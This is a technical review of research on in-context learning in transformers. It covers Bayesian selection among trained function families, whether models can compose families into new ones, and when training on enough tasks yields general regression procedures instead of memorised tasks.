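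Suppose the noise variance is 1, the inputs favour neither cluster, and the average squared errors are 0.5 for α and 1 for β. After 10 examples, the ratio has shifted towards α by a factor of e^2.5, about 12. After 40 examples, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the prediction comes almost entirely from α. If the two errors are nearly equal, the prediction stays a blend for much longer.

When tasks also vary within each cluster, the model adjusts each cluster's function to the prompt, and the evidence between clusters levels off. For the inputs, the difference in squared distance is divided by

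1 + (n + 1) σ_μ² / σ_x²

where n is the number of examples and σ_μ² measures how much the average input varies within a cluster. A cluster with a distant centre may still contain tasks that match the prompt, so more examples do not count against it indefinitely. The prediction can then remain a blend however long the prompt is.

Wang and colleagues' theorem covers this more general case. It states that if α's central function has lower average error on the prompt than β's, the outputs shift the weights towards α or leave them unchanged. They call this a preference for low test error, although the error is measured on the prompt examples, not on the query. The proof has a serious gap because it assumes that the matrix xxᵀ, formed from a single input x, has no eigenvalue below 1. With more than one input variable, such a matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero, so the assumption can't hold.

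A similar conclusion holds if the example inputs vary equally in all directions, because both the error on the prompt and the Bayesian weight then depend only on how far a cluster's centre is from the best-fitting coefficients. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the two measures can rank the clusters differently.

Wang and colleagues checked the rule numerically with four clusters in three dimensions and a ReLU network as the test function. When the clusters differed only in their functions, the clusters with lower error received more weight. When they differed only in their input centres, the clusters closer to the test inputs received more weight. These calculations used the exact Bayesian formula, so they illustrate the rule but do not show that a trained transformer follows it.

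Every cluster in the theorem consists of linear functions, so the theorem covers a choice between regions of one family. A predictor choosing between different families also has to account for how broad each family is.

### Recognising a trained family

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, designed a choice between two function families with an exact Bayesian answer that they could calculate. Each task is a one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15 onto themselves. In half the training prompts, the mapping is a rotation, which adds a fixed number c and wraps round after 15. In the other half, it can be any one-to-one mapping.

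Every rotation is also a one-to-one mapping, so the broad family fits every prompt perfectly, and low error alone would never favour rotations. But if two examples show the same shift, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation. This is because the first example determines the second output under a rotation, whereas an arbitrary one-to-one mapping had only a 1 in 15 chance of producing it. A third matching example raises the odds to 210 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

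A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to choose among the function families it was trained on. Dalal and colleagues used its predictions to infer the probability it gave to rotations, which differed from the exact probability by 0.04 on average. When an example broke the pattern, the model immediately stopped treating the mapping as a rotation. For a model trained on mappings that swap numbers in pairs, alongside arbitrary mappings, the difference was less than 0.004. When the alternatives were swaps and cycles of three, neither of which contains the other, it was about 0.001.

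However, the same kind of network failed completely on mappings of the form ax + b modulo 17, even though half of its training prompts came from that family. The probability it gave to the family was off by 0.87, and a model with 25 million weights did no better. Recognising such a mapping requires a form of division, which the networks apparently didn't learn. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so better training might solve the problem.

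This result limits what family selection can explain. A model may fail to use the best family in its training mixture because it never learned to recognise that family.

### Whether models do more than select

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves the narrower claim in one very simple case, a network with a single layer of linear attention trained on linear functions. Wang and colleagues point out that on prompts from any other kind of function, the network's error equals that of the best linear predictor plus a term that depends on the prompt. The trained layer's output is always linear in the query, so it cannot fit a curve. The proof doesn't carry over to deep transformers, which can represent curves.

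In these experiments, deep transformers trained on one to three function families failed to generalise beyond them. An ideal Bayesian predictor with the same training would fail too, so training did not reward learning anything more general. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training produces, but leave open whether a transformer trained on many more families would learn a method that works outside all of them.

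The claim that models only select among trained families is also hard to test when some of those families are flexible. A model that can fit something close to a ReLU network to any prompt will predict well on many functions that its training never included. One could describe this as selecting a trained family or as applying a general procedure, and both descriptions lead to the same predictions. The claim is easier to test when the trained families are rigid, as lines and cosines are.

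Size is another limitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether their results apply to large language models, which are trained on a vast range of tasks. Their tests on Llama models were consistent with their other results, but involved labels and words. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model that read numbers as discrete tokens, as a language model does, but could not reduce its loss significantly.

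It is also unclear how a network chooses. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs weights with which a transformer carries out least squares and ridge regression on the examples in its prompt. It also shows that a transformer can use the prompt to choose between such methods, for instance between predicting a number and predicting a class. However, training may not find these weights. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still lists how transformers select the correct rule as an open question.

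Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a million linear functions and found that adding more did not improve results on quadratics or ReLU networks. Naim and colleagues trained models on polynomials of several degrees, for example degrees 1 and 9, or degrees 1, 3 and 5. Results improved on some of the degrees in between, but higher degrees remained difficult. Naim and colleagues define each family as the polynomials up to a given degree, so training on degree 9 already covers all the lower degrees, and only higher degrees are unseen. The models learned the degrees one after another and partly forgot the earlier ones, which makes the results harder to interpret.

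Zhang and colleagues came closest to a test with many families, increasing the number of base functions to 16 and also trying a set of polynomials. Models trained only on the base functions still failed on combinations of them. Models that saw a few combinations in training usually learned new ones, so whether training includes any combinations seems to matter more than the number of families.

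## Combining trained families into new ones

To fit 0.5 sin x + 0.8 cos 2x, a model that can fit multiples of sin x and multiples of cos 2x only has to fit both parts to the same examples and add the results. Zhang and colleagues found that transformers generally do this only if their training included some combinations.

Both models in the main comparison trained on four base families: φ sin x, φ cos x, φ sin 2x and φ cos 2x. The first model also trained on φ sin 3x, and the second on the sums φ₁ sin x + φ₂ sin 2x. The four base families can be paired into six sums, five of which neither model had seen in training. With 31 to 40 examples in the prompt, the first model's mean squared error on these five was about 0.051, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23. The second model's was about 0.0017, or a typical error of about 0.04.

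Even if all of the second model's error came from a single sum, its error on that sum would be less than 0.01. So it must have predicted φ₁ cos x + φ₂ cos 2x well, although the sum it trained on contains neither term.

### The geometry of sums, products and compositions

Any function a sin x + b cos x + c sin 2x + d cos 2x corresponds to a point (a, b, c, d) in a four-dimensional space. Each base family is one axis, and a sum of functions from two families lies in the plane through their axes but on neither axis. The first model was trained only on functions along these four axes and a fifth axis for sin 3x. The second model was also trained on functions from one of the six planes through pairs of the four axes.

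Selecting a single family keeps only one term of a two-family combination, but a correct prediction needs both. For 0.5 sin x + 0.8 cos 2x, the best single-family fit is 0.8 cos 2x, which leaves 28% of the average squared output over a full period unexplained.

Products and compositions fit this picture less neatly, as some standard identities show.

| Combination | Equivalent form | Position |
|---|---|---|
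| φ₁ sin x + φ₂ cos x | A shifted wave, A sin(x + δ) | Between two axes |
| sin x × cos x | ½ sin 2x | On a trained axis |
| sin x × cos 2x | ½ sin 3x − ½ sin x | Between axes, if sin 3x is one of them |
| sin 2x × cos 2x | ½ sin 4x | Outside the space |
| sin(φ cos x) | An endless sum of cos x, cos 3x, cos 5x, … | Outside, by an amount that depends on φ |

In the last row, the best multiple of cos x leaves 0.2% of the average squared output unexplained when φ = 1, but 46% when φ = 3. The same composition can therefore be practically a trained function or a new one, depending on the size of the inner coefficient.

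Zhang and colleagues found the same broad pattern for products and compositions as for sums. A detail of the set-up may explain the first model's surprisingly high error on sin x × cos x. They added an offset to every base function, with a size that depends on the frequency. If the offset c is a constant that also enters the product, the result is

(φ₁ sin x + c)(φ₂ cos x + c) = ½ φ₁φ₂ sin 2x + cφ₁ sin x + cφ₂ cos x + c²

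This has components along three axes as well as a constant, so it no longer belongs to a trained family.

They also tested function fitting on a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model LLaMA-3, and ran experiments on translation and tool-calling (writing calls to other software). Their overall conclusion matches the pattern for sums. Training on mixed tasks even improved performance on the simple ones. The LLaMA-3 test shows what fine-tuning adds, but it cannot establish that a combination was unseen, because the model's original training text may well have contained sums of sines.

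### Why a very simple network can add

By contrast, Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on functions that were each a multiple of one of three cosines, and it also predicted sums of these functions. They found the same result with three Hermite polynomials, which are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian.

Their theory explains how this can happen in a network with one layer of linear attention, which uses the attention scores directly instead of first turning them into positive weights. The task is a linear function with coefficient vector w. After training to the lowest possible loss, the network computes

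prediction = x · A · (1/m) Σ xᵢyᵢ

where x is the query, m is the number of examples and A is a matrix fixed during training. The sum is a single gradient step towards the least-squares solution, starting from zero. With many examples and independent inputs of variance 1, it approaches w. The matrix A then decides how much of w to keep in each direction. In this set-up, the best fraction to keep works out as

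n / (n + 1 + (T + σ²)/v)

Here n is the number of examples in each training prompt, v is the variance of the training coefficients in that direction, T is their total variance over all directions, and σ² is the noise variance.

Suppose there are four coefficients, and each training task has exactly one that is non-zero, with variance 1. Each coefficient is non-zero in a quarter of the tasks, so v = ¼ and T = 1. With 40 noiseless examples, the network keeps 40/45, or 89%, of every coefficient, whether a task has one non-zero coefficient or four.

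The formula depends only on the variance in each direction, so training tasks that lie on the axes produce the same network as tasks spread evenly over the whole space, if the variances match. The network handles sums because it is too simple to represent that its training tasks always lay on an axis, not because it has learned anything about addition.

If all the training tasks come from a Gaussian distribution on a single subspace, v is close to zero in every other direction, and the network discards almost all of any component in those directions. Kwon and colleagues used five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space and gave the remaining directions a variance of 0.00001. With training prompts of 200 examples, the network would keep about 0.04% of any component in those directions. The result depends on which directions training covers, so a single Gaussian spread over the whole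 space would have worked as well as several narrow ones.

The theorem's guarantee requires more examples per prompt as the number of subspaces grows, because each subspace receives a smaller share of the training tasks. For five-dimensional subspaces and noiseless data, it guarantees a squared error below 0.5 when prompts have more than 99 examples for two subspaces, or more than 189 for four. Least squares would need only 10 and 20 examples, respectively, to recover the coefficients exactly.

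The theory also held for a six-layer GPT-2 model on the same linear problems. When the model was trained on two subspaces, its error at every angle between them fell almost to zero with long prompts. When it was trained on one, its error matched the theoretical value. Kwon and colleagues also prove that a low-rank change to the weights is enough to add the missing subspace, which suggests that the trained matrix A causes the failure rather than the architecture.

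### Why the two experiments disagree

The difference between one-layer linear attention and a deep transformer can't explain why the results differ, since the deep model of Kwon and colleagues also learned sums. The dimension of the families can't explain it either, because in both wave experiments each family had one free coefficient and the whole space had only a few dimensions.

Part of the answer may be that the training objective barely distinguishes the two methods. For noiseless functions on four axes, a model needs two examples to identify the function if it selects an axis, and four if it fits all four coefficients. Once a prompt contains four examples, both methods predict every training function perfectly. Training therefore rewards selection only at the start of each prompt, and any preference between the methods on longer prompts must come from something else, such as the network's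 design or the course of its training.

The scoring rule could then matter. Kwon and colleagues define the training loss on the final prediction alone, and by default they used prompts of 150 examples, so selecting an axis would bring no benefit. A model scored at every prompt length would benefit from selecting an axis on short prompts, and it may keep doing so on long ones. Selection no longer works on all the training data once it includes the sums φ₁ sin x + φ₂ sin 2x, because no single axis fits them. This would explain why one family of sums was enough for Zhang and colleagues, but nobody has tested this directly.

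The offsets could also matter. If each frequency has its own offset, the average level of the outputs helps to identify the family, which makes selection easier. A sum would include two offsets, so its average level may not have appeared in the first model's training data.

The two groups also measured success differently. Kwon and colleagues tested weighted averages of the cosines, with positive weights that add up to one. An equal average of three cosines has a third of the average squared output of a single cosine, so the same relative error looks a third as large on their plots. A "negligible" error is therefore less impressive when the weights are nearly equal, although a model trained on one cosine did visibly worse on the same mixtures.

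The length of training may also matter. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form ax + by modulo p, meaning the remainder when ax + by is divided by p. With enough different pairs (a, b) in training, the models predicted correctly for pairs they had never seen. Deeper models lost this ability as training continued, so the researchers had to stop training early to preserve it. All these functions belong to one family, but the result shows that a network can learn a solution that generalises more broadly and then lose it while the training objective stays the same.

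Fan, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Transformers Can Learn Meta-skills for Task Generalization in In-Context Learning*, they report that transformers learn unseen function families in context. They attribute this to "meta-skills" for composing the families the transformers know, and argue that such generalisation could not occur without them. The linear-attention result is a counterexample for sums, because a network with a single fixed matrix learns them without any skill for composing. Success on a family outside the span would be better evidence for a meta-skill.

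### Splitting a new task into trained steps

A sum of a sine and a cosine is difficult partly because the prompt shows only the total, so the model has to work out how much of each output came from each function. If the prompt showed the two parts separately, each would be a kind of problem the model was trained on.

Tong and colleagues analyse this second situation. An ideal Bayesian predictor cannot select a task with zero prior probability. But if the task is a chain of K steps that all occurred in training, and the prompt shows the result after each one, the predictor can identify the steps separately. Their bound on the gap between the probability the model gives an output and the correct probability is

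error ≤ Σₖ [ βₖ exp(−αₖN) + εₖ ], summed over the K steps

N is the number of worked examples. αₖ is the rate at which those examples rule out other known tasks at step k, and βₖ covers fixed difficulties such as a low prior probability for the step. The remainder εₖ is the difference between the real network and the ideal predictor, and more examples may not reduce it.

A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris illustrates what affects αₖ. Both pairs fit "capital city" and "largest city" equally well, so they don't determine which answer to give for the United States. Adding a pair of Australia and Sydney would rule out "capital city", because Australia's capital is Canberra.

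The errors from each step add up, so if each of ten steps contributes an error of at most 0.01, the bound for the whole chain is 0.1. A single step with an error of 0.3 would contribute more than the other nine together. Using more steps is therefore better only if it makes the individual steps much easier.

Tong and colleagues' supporting experiment is weak. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six-digit addition, then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. One plan used six-digit additions and other steps the model had been trained on. The other plan required seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and this plan performed worse than answering directly. The comparison illustrates how a bad step ruins a plan, but the second plan could hardly have succeeded because it included the unsolved problem as a step. The theory also leaves open whether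 a model could discover a plan from inputs and final outputs.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test. Each task has k secret positions in a string of d bits, and the correct output is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 such tasks. When the examples gave only the final answer, transformers stayed close to chance on held-out tasks, however many other tasks they were trained on. When every example also listed the running result after each secret bit, accuracy on held-out tasks became nearly perfect.

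With the intermediate results, the model can find the secret positions one at a time. The first listed value always equals one of the input bits, so a few examples are enough to identify that bit's position. The second value then reveals the second position, and so on. The model makes k choices among d positions, which is easier than choosing among all possible sets of positions at once. For 15 bits, training on about 122 randomly chosen tasks gave over 95% accuracy on the rest, even with seven secret positions, where there are about 6,400 tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues could also read the secret position for each step from the network's internal state with at least 91% accuracy, so the network probably identifies the steps one at a time.

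Which tasks were left out of training mattered more than how many. The tasks used ten bits and three secret positions. When training excluded every task that used bits 4 and 6 together, accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2%, because training had included each bit without the other. When training instead excluded every task whose second secret position was bit 5, accuracy on the excluded tasks fell to 45.6%, no better than guessing. About 100 of the 120 possible tasks remained in training, and bit 5 still appeared as the first or third secret position. But the model had learned a separate set of options for each step, and bit 5 was missing from the set for the second step.

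*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also finds that results depend heavily on how much the test combinations differ from those in training. It attributes much of the variation to two factors, "composition equivalence" and "module coverage", both in models trained on final outputs and in models trained on every step. A single average over held-out combinations can hide this variation.

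These parity tasks show that a model can assemble a task it has never seen when it can identify each part separately. They are not an unseen family, however, because they share one form and the successful prompts show the intermediate values.

### When the prompt contains the parts separately

A prompt can also demonstrate the parts of a task in separate examples and leave the model to connect them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve open language models. In one of the tasks, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The prompts mixed examples of each operation with a few examples of both together, and the query required both.

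More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate operations made the models worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they performed an operation alone more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. When the researchers changed the symbols in the combined examples and the query, the separate examples lost most of their influence, because the models had largely been matching the query to examples by its symbols.

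The models seem to select among the tasks in the prompt rather than compose them. Adding the intermediate steps to the combined examples did not reliably help. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-task example as a combined one with a step missing, which showed where its operation belonged in the sequence. At least part of the difficulty was therefore working out the place of each operation. The twelve models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

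### Induction heads

Transformers compose operations internally. A layer usually runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A previous-token head copies information about each token (a word or part of a word) to the position after it. An induction head in a later layer uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and attends to the token that followed it. If the text contains "A B" and later "A", the two heads together predict "B". Neither head can do this alone, because the first handles position and the second compares tokens.

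In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. They tested the models on repeated segments of 25 tokens, drawn from a different distribution. A two-layer model suddenly learned to copy these after about 2,000 training steps. At the same point in training, the first layer's output directions aligned with the second layer's input directions. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common.

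They then disabled induction heads in large language models. In one test, the prompt used arbitrary symbols to label objects as sports, plants or animals. Removing 50 induction heads hurt accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads. Removing induction heads made little difference when the prompt used the ordinary labels, perhaps because the models already knew the categories. The heads also mattered for school mathematics with written steps. Removing 250 of them cut the accuracy of Llama2-70B from 59% to 1%, while removing random heads cut it to 50%. The accuracy of Llama3-70B fell from 89% to 51% without the induction heads and to 87% without random heads.

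Song and colleagues present this as evidence that composition underlies generalisation beyond the training distribution. It is good evidence that joining two simple operations lets a rule work on new symbols and longer sequences, but the rule was the same in training and testing. The network learned to connect the two heads during training because copying required it. To predict a sum after training only on its parts, the network would have to connect two operations in a way that training never rewarded.

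### New families or one larger family

Zhang and colleagues' second model learned the five new sums from the prompt, although they were families it was not trained on. This result rules out the strictest version of family selection, in which a model can only fit one trained family at a time.

But as with the three cosines, one can also treat the sums as members of one larger family, here with four coefficients. A model that fits this larger family to every prompt would handle the base functions, the trained sum and the new sums by the same method. The disagreement over sums is then about whether the "pretraining hypothesis space", Wang and colleagues' term for the set of functions a model has learned to fit, contains only the separate base functions or all their linear combinations.

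The larger family is the simpler explanation, since a network with one layer of linear attention already behaves this way. A model that fits all four coefficients should predict a sum of three or four base families as well as a sum of two, whereas a model that always picks two families and adds their fits should not. The two methods also differ in how many examples they need. For a noiseless sum of two families, three examples are normally enough to find the right pair and its coefficients, while fitting all four coefficients requires four.

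Neither outcome would show that the model can combine families in ways that its training didn't imply. Showing that requires a target outside the span, such as sin 2x × cos 2x, which is outside it for both models in the sum experiment. If a model trained only on the base functions and their sums could learn this product from a prompt, a larger family of sums would not explain its success.

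## Memorised tasks and general procedures

A transformer trained on a fixed set of linear functions can reach a low training error either by storing the functions and using the prompt to identify the right one, or by fitting a linear function to the prompt's examples from scratch. Only the second method works on a linear function that was not in the training set. This distinction resembles the one between selecting a trained family and learning a new one, but it applies to single functions, or tasks, rather than families. Single tasks are easier to study because experimenters can vary the number of training tasks and compare the network with an exact formula for each method.

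### Two predictors for linear regression

Suppose training contained M coefficient vectors w₁, …, w_M in equal shares, and the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The best predictor for these tasks is a posterior average over the stored vectors:

w_stored = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the squared error of task i on the prompt examples, as in the selection rule for clusters. If the coefficients instead have a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the best predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ², whose weights are w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

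Suppose the two stored tasks are f(a, b) = a and f(a, b) = b, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt's examples come from a third task, 2a + b, so the output is 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). The stored tasks have total squared errors of 2 and 4 on these examples, so the first gets e⁴ (about 55) times as much weight as the second. At the query (1, 1), both stored tasks give 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1, but the correct answer is 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients as 1.6 and 0.8 and predicts 2.4.

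If the prompt repeats each example ten times, ridge regression predicts 2.93. The stored-task predictor still predicts 1, with practically all its weight on the first task. More examples increase the weight on the closest stored task, but they can't bring the prediction any closer to the new task.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured which of the two predictors a transformer resembles. The tasks were linear functions of eight variables, with up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. In the main comparison, they trained every model on 128 million prompts but varied the number of distinct tasks those prompts came from. They then tested each model on its training tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution.

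With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the stored-task predictor: they were close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The stored-task predictor also approaches ridge regression once the stored tasks are dense enough, but the models did so with far fewer tasks. As a result, their training error was slightly above the lowest possible.

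Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of prompts per task. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more prompts brought the model closer to the stored-task predictor, while above it they brought the model closer to ridge regression. A model with 5,000 training tasks may therefore do fairly well on new tasks and yet get worse at them with further training.

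The threshold depends on the experimental setup. It was near 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered it, while extra layers, wider embeddings and more input variables raised it. Bigger networks may have higher thresholds because they can store more tasks.

By contrast, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of training tasks. Such a layer cannot compute the exponential weights pᵢ, so it cannot work by storing tasks.

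The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks and lay among them. The results show that a transformer can generalise to new tasks that lie between known ones, but not whether it can generalise to a whole region of tasks left out of training.

### Leaving out a region of tasks

Goddard and colleagues tested this with the angle-restricted linear functions described earlier, where each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap containing the points within an angle φ of a fixed direction v. They trained 12 ten-layer transformers, one for each φ from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and gave them prompts of up to 50 examples. The test tasks came from bands five degrees wide at various angles from v, including bands on the far side of the sphere.

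For caps narrower than about 120 degrees, the models predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. For wider caps, the error was low and almost the same at every angle, including those left out of training. When the outputs had a noise variance of 0.25, this change happened at a cap width of about 135 degrees.

These angles cover more of the sphere than one might expect. In ten dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to 90 degrees from any given direction, so a wide cap covers nearly the whole sphere.

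| Angle φ of the cap | Share of the sphere it covers in ten dimensions |
|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% |
| 60° | 6% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 105° | 78% |
| 120° | 94% |
| 135° | 99% |

The models that succeeded everywhere had thus trained on at least nine tenths of the task space. But a test task opposite v is still 60 degrees from the nearest training task when φ is 120 degrees. Goddard and colleagues also found the change at about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where that cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the sphere covered. Models with two, three and ten layers changed at the same point.

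On tasks inside their own cap, the specialised models did better than least squares when the prompt was short, because a narrow prior supplies information that the examples don't. The model with the narrowest cap did worse than least squares on long prompts. The general models performed about as well as least squares throughout, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten noiseless examples. This similarity is further evidence that they had learned something close to the standard method.

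Models trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also generalised to coefficient vectors shorter than any in training. Goddard and colleagues report this only for shorter vectors, which is consistent with the failures that Naim and colleagues found with large coefficients.

#### How many tasks and how wide a cap

In these experiments, new training tasks were drawn for every prompt. To see how the number of training tasks matters, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap angles and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error for that kind of test. The results fell into three regimes.

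| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Fail | Fail |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeed | Fail |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeed | Succeed |

The boundaries run diagonally, so the number of tasks a model needs depends on the width of the cap. Models trained on few tasks spread over a wide cap failed even inside the cap, probably because the tasks were too sparse.

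Here, 2,048 tasks or fewer were enough for the error to fall below a cut-off. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues, above 16,000 tasks, is instead the point past which further training no longer moves the model towards its memorised tasks. Their training run was also longer, at 128 million prompts compared with about 7 million here.

#### Nonlinear tasks

Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in two nonlinear problems. In one, the model predicted a label that depends only on whether w · x is positive, and the change came at about 135 degrees. In the other, each task was a small ReLU network with three inputs, three hidden units and 12 parameters. The change came at about 60 degrees when all 12 parameters formed one point on a sphere, and at about 135 degrees when each layer's parameters formed a point on their own sphere.

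The ReLU results are harder to interpret because the angle between two networks' parameters does not measure how different their functions are. On the single sphere, the networks at the centre of the cap and at the opposite point are 180 degrees apart, but both have output weights that are all zero and so compute the zero function. Swapping two hidden units also changes the parameters without changing the function, so some functions from outside the cap can occur inside it. The 60-degree figure may therefore overstate how far the model generalised.

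### Would an ideal Bayesian predictor fail?

Goddard and colleagues argue that the best possible predictor for the training distribution would fail outside the cap, so the transformers succeed there only because they don't match it. They reason that the prior gives zero probability to every task outside the cap, so the posterior does too, and the Bayesian estimate of w must lie on the cap. For a task outside the cap, the best available estimate is therefore the closest task on the cap.

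The step from the posterior to the estimate is wrong as stated. The estimate is the posterior mean, and an average of points on a sphere normally lies inside the sphere. In the worked example, the stored vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length one, but their midpoint (½, ½) has length 0.71. The estimate is only guaranteed to lie in the convex hull of the cap, which consists of all vectors of length at most one whose component along v is at least cos φ.

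Without this correction, the closest-task benchmark that Goddard and colleagues used can be four times too high. If φ is 120 degrees and the true task is −v, directly opposite the centre of the cap, the closest points on the cap form its rim, 60 degrees away. Each has a squared distance of 1 from −v. But a posterior spread evenly around the rim has its mean at −½v, with a squared distance of only 0.25.

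Their conclusion still holds at this angle. Every vector in the hull has a component of at least −½ along v, so no Bayesian estimate can have a squared error below 0.25 at −v. A model that counts as successful in the grid of 480 has an error below 0.04 there. But for a cap of 150 degrees, the smallest possible squared error at −v is only about 0.02, so this argument no longer rules out a Bayesian explanation, and one would have to compute the posterior mean itself to do so.

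The argument also holds only if the outputs contain some noise. With ten or more noiseless examples of a task outside the cap, Bayes' rule gives no prediction, just as it gives none for the sum of a line and a cosine.

"Non-Bayesian" here means only that the model departs from the Bayesian predictor for its actual training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior, and Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their models. Imperfect fitting does not explain the success by itself, because something must also make the model depart from that predictor in a useful way. The transformers that Yadlowsky and colleagues tested on sums of lines and cosines also had no training signal for such prompts, and their output was erratic.

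### Generalisation that comes before memorisation

Several papers from 2026 look for the answer in the order in which a network learns things.

#### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Training used a fixed set of K chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities.

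They compared the network with four predictors. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A.

| Predictor | Method | Prediction for the example |
|---|---|---|
| General, single states | Count how often each state has occurred | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| General, pairs | Count what has followed the current state | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Memorising, single states | Identify the stored chain from state counts, then use its table | Depends on the stored chains |
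| Memorising, pairs | Identify the stored chain from pairs of neighbours, then use its table | Depends on the stored chains |

(The exact predictors also smooth the counts, a step the example omits.) Of the two predictors that use pairs, the general one is the best possible for new chains, and the memorising one is the best possible for the training chains.

Every network began by counting single states. Networks trained on few chains then memorised them. Those trained on more than about 94 chains abruptly switched to counting pairs of states, using an induction head, and so predicted new chains well. For a range of chain numbers above 94, this ability was temporary, and the networks switched to memorising with further training.

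Gibson and colleagues traced the memorising method to a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. It averages information about all the neighbouring pairs in the prompt into one list of numbers, the task vector, which later layers use to look up the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B.

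The threshold at 94 appears to depend on whether the induction head or the memorising circuit develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit gets ahead early receives most of the further training. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

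They estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the network never memorises because it cannot store enough tables. This number is an extrapolation. The time before the network starts memorising grows steeply with K, and the curve fitted to these times becomes infinite near 7,000. They also estimated the threshold from the share of chains that the network memorises, and got about 5,000.

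The two thresholds help explain the earlier results. A model trained on an intermediate number of tasks can generalise well if training stops early enough but lose the ability if training continues, as Raventós and colleagues saw below their threshold. Their threshold also rose with the size of the network, as a limit on storage would.

#### Generalisation as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give an account that doesn't involve competing circuits. They return to linear regression but replace the transformer with kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between whole prompts and learns no features. These kernel methods learn simple polynomials of the input before complicated ones.

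The stored-task predictor is a complicated function of the prompt, but one can split it into polynomial terms. The simplest term predicts with the average training task. If that average is zero, the next important term is

prediction = (1/(n + d + 1)) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

for n examples, d input variables of variance 1 and the query x. It has degree three, since it multiplies an output, an example input and the query. It is also the single gradient step that one layer of linear attention computes, and for long prompts it comes close to ridge regression. On average it recovers a fraction n/(n + d + 1) of the true coefficients, or 64% with 16 examples and eight variables.

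This term depends only on the average and spread of the training tasks, not on any particular stored task. The terms of higher degree pull the prediction towards individual stored tasks. They depend on finer statistics, such as whether the tasks are lopsided or have unusually many extreme values. A Gaussian distribution has none of these finer statistics, so ridge regression lacks the corresponding terms. A learner that adds terms in order of degree therefore generalises before it memorises.

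The account predicts that training on a few well-chosen tasks can be enough for a model to generalise to new ones. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple network with fixed features on four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that they averaged zero and were spread equally in all directions. The network began to fit the degree-three term after about a million training prompts, and once it had learned that term, it predicted new tasks almost perfectly. After a billion prompts, it had still not begun to memorise the four training tasks.

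They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each, keeping the tasks' average and spread the same but varying how far their fourth-order statistics departed from those of a Gaussian distribution. Models trained on ordinary random tasks memorised earliest. Reducing the departure delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the model general throughout training. This is strong evidence that the number of tasks does not matter in itself. A larger random sample helps at least partly because its statistics are closer to those of the full distribution.

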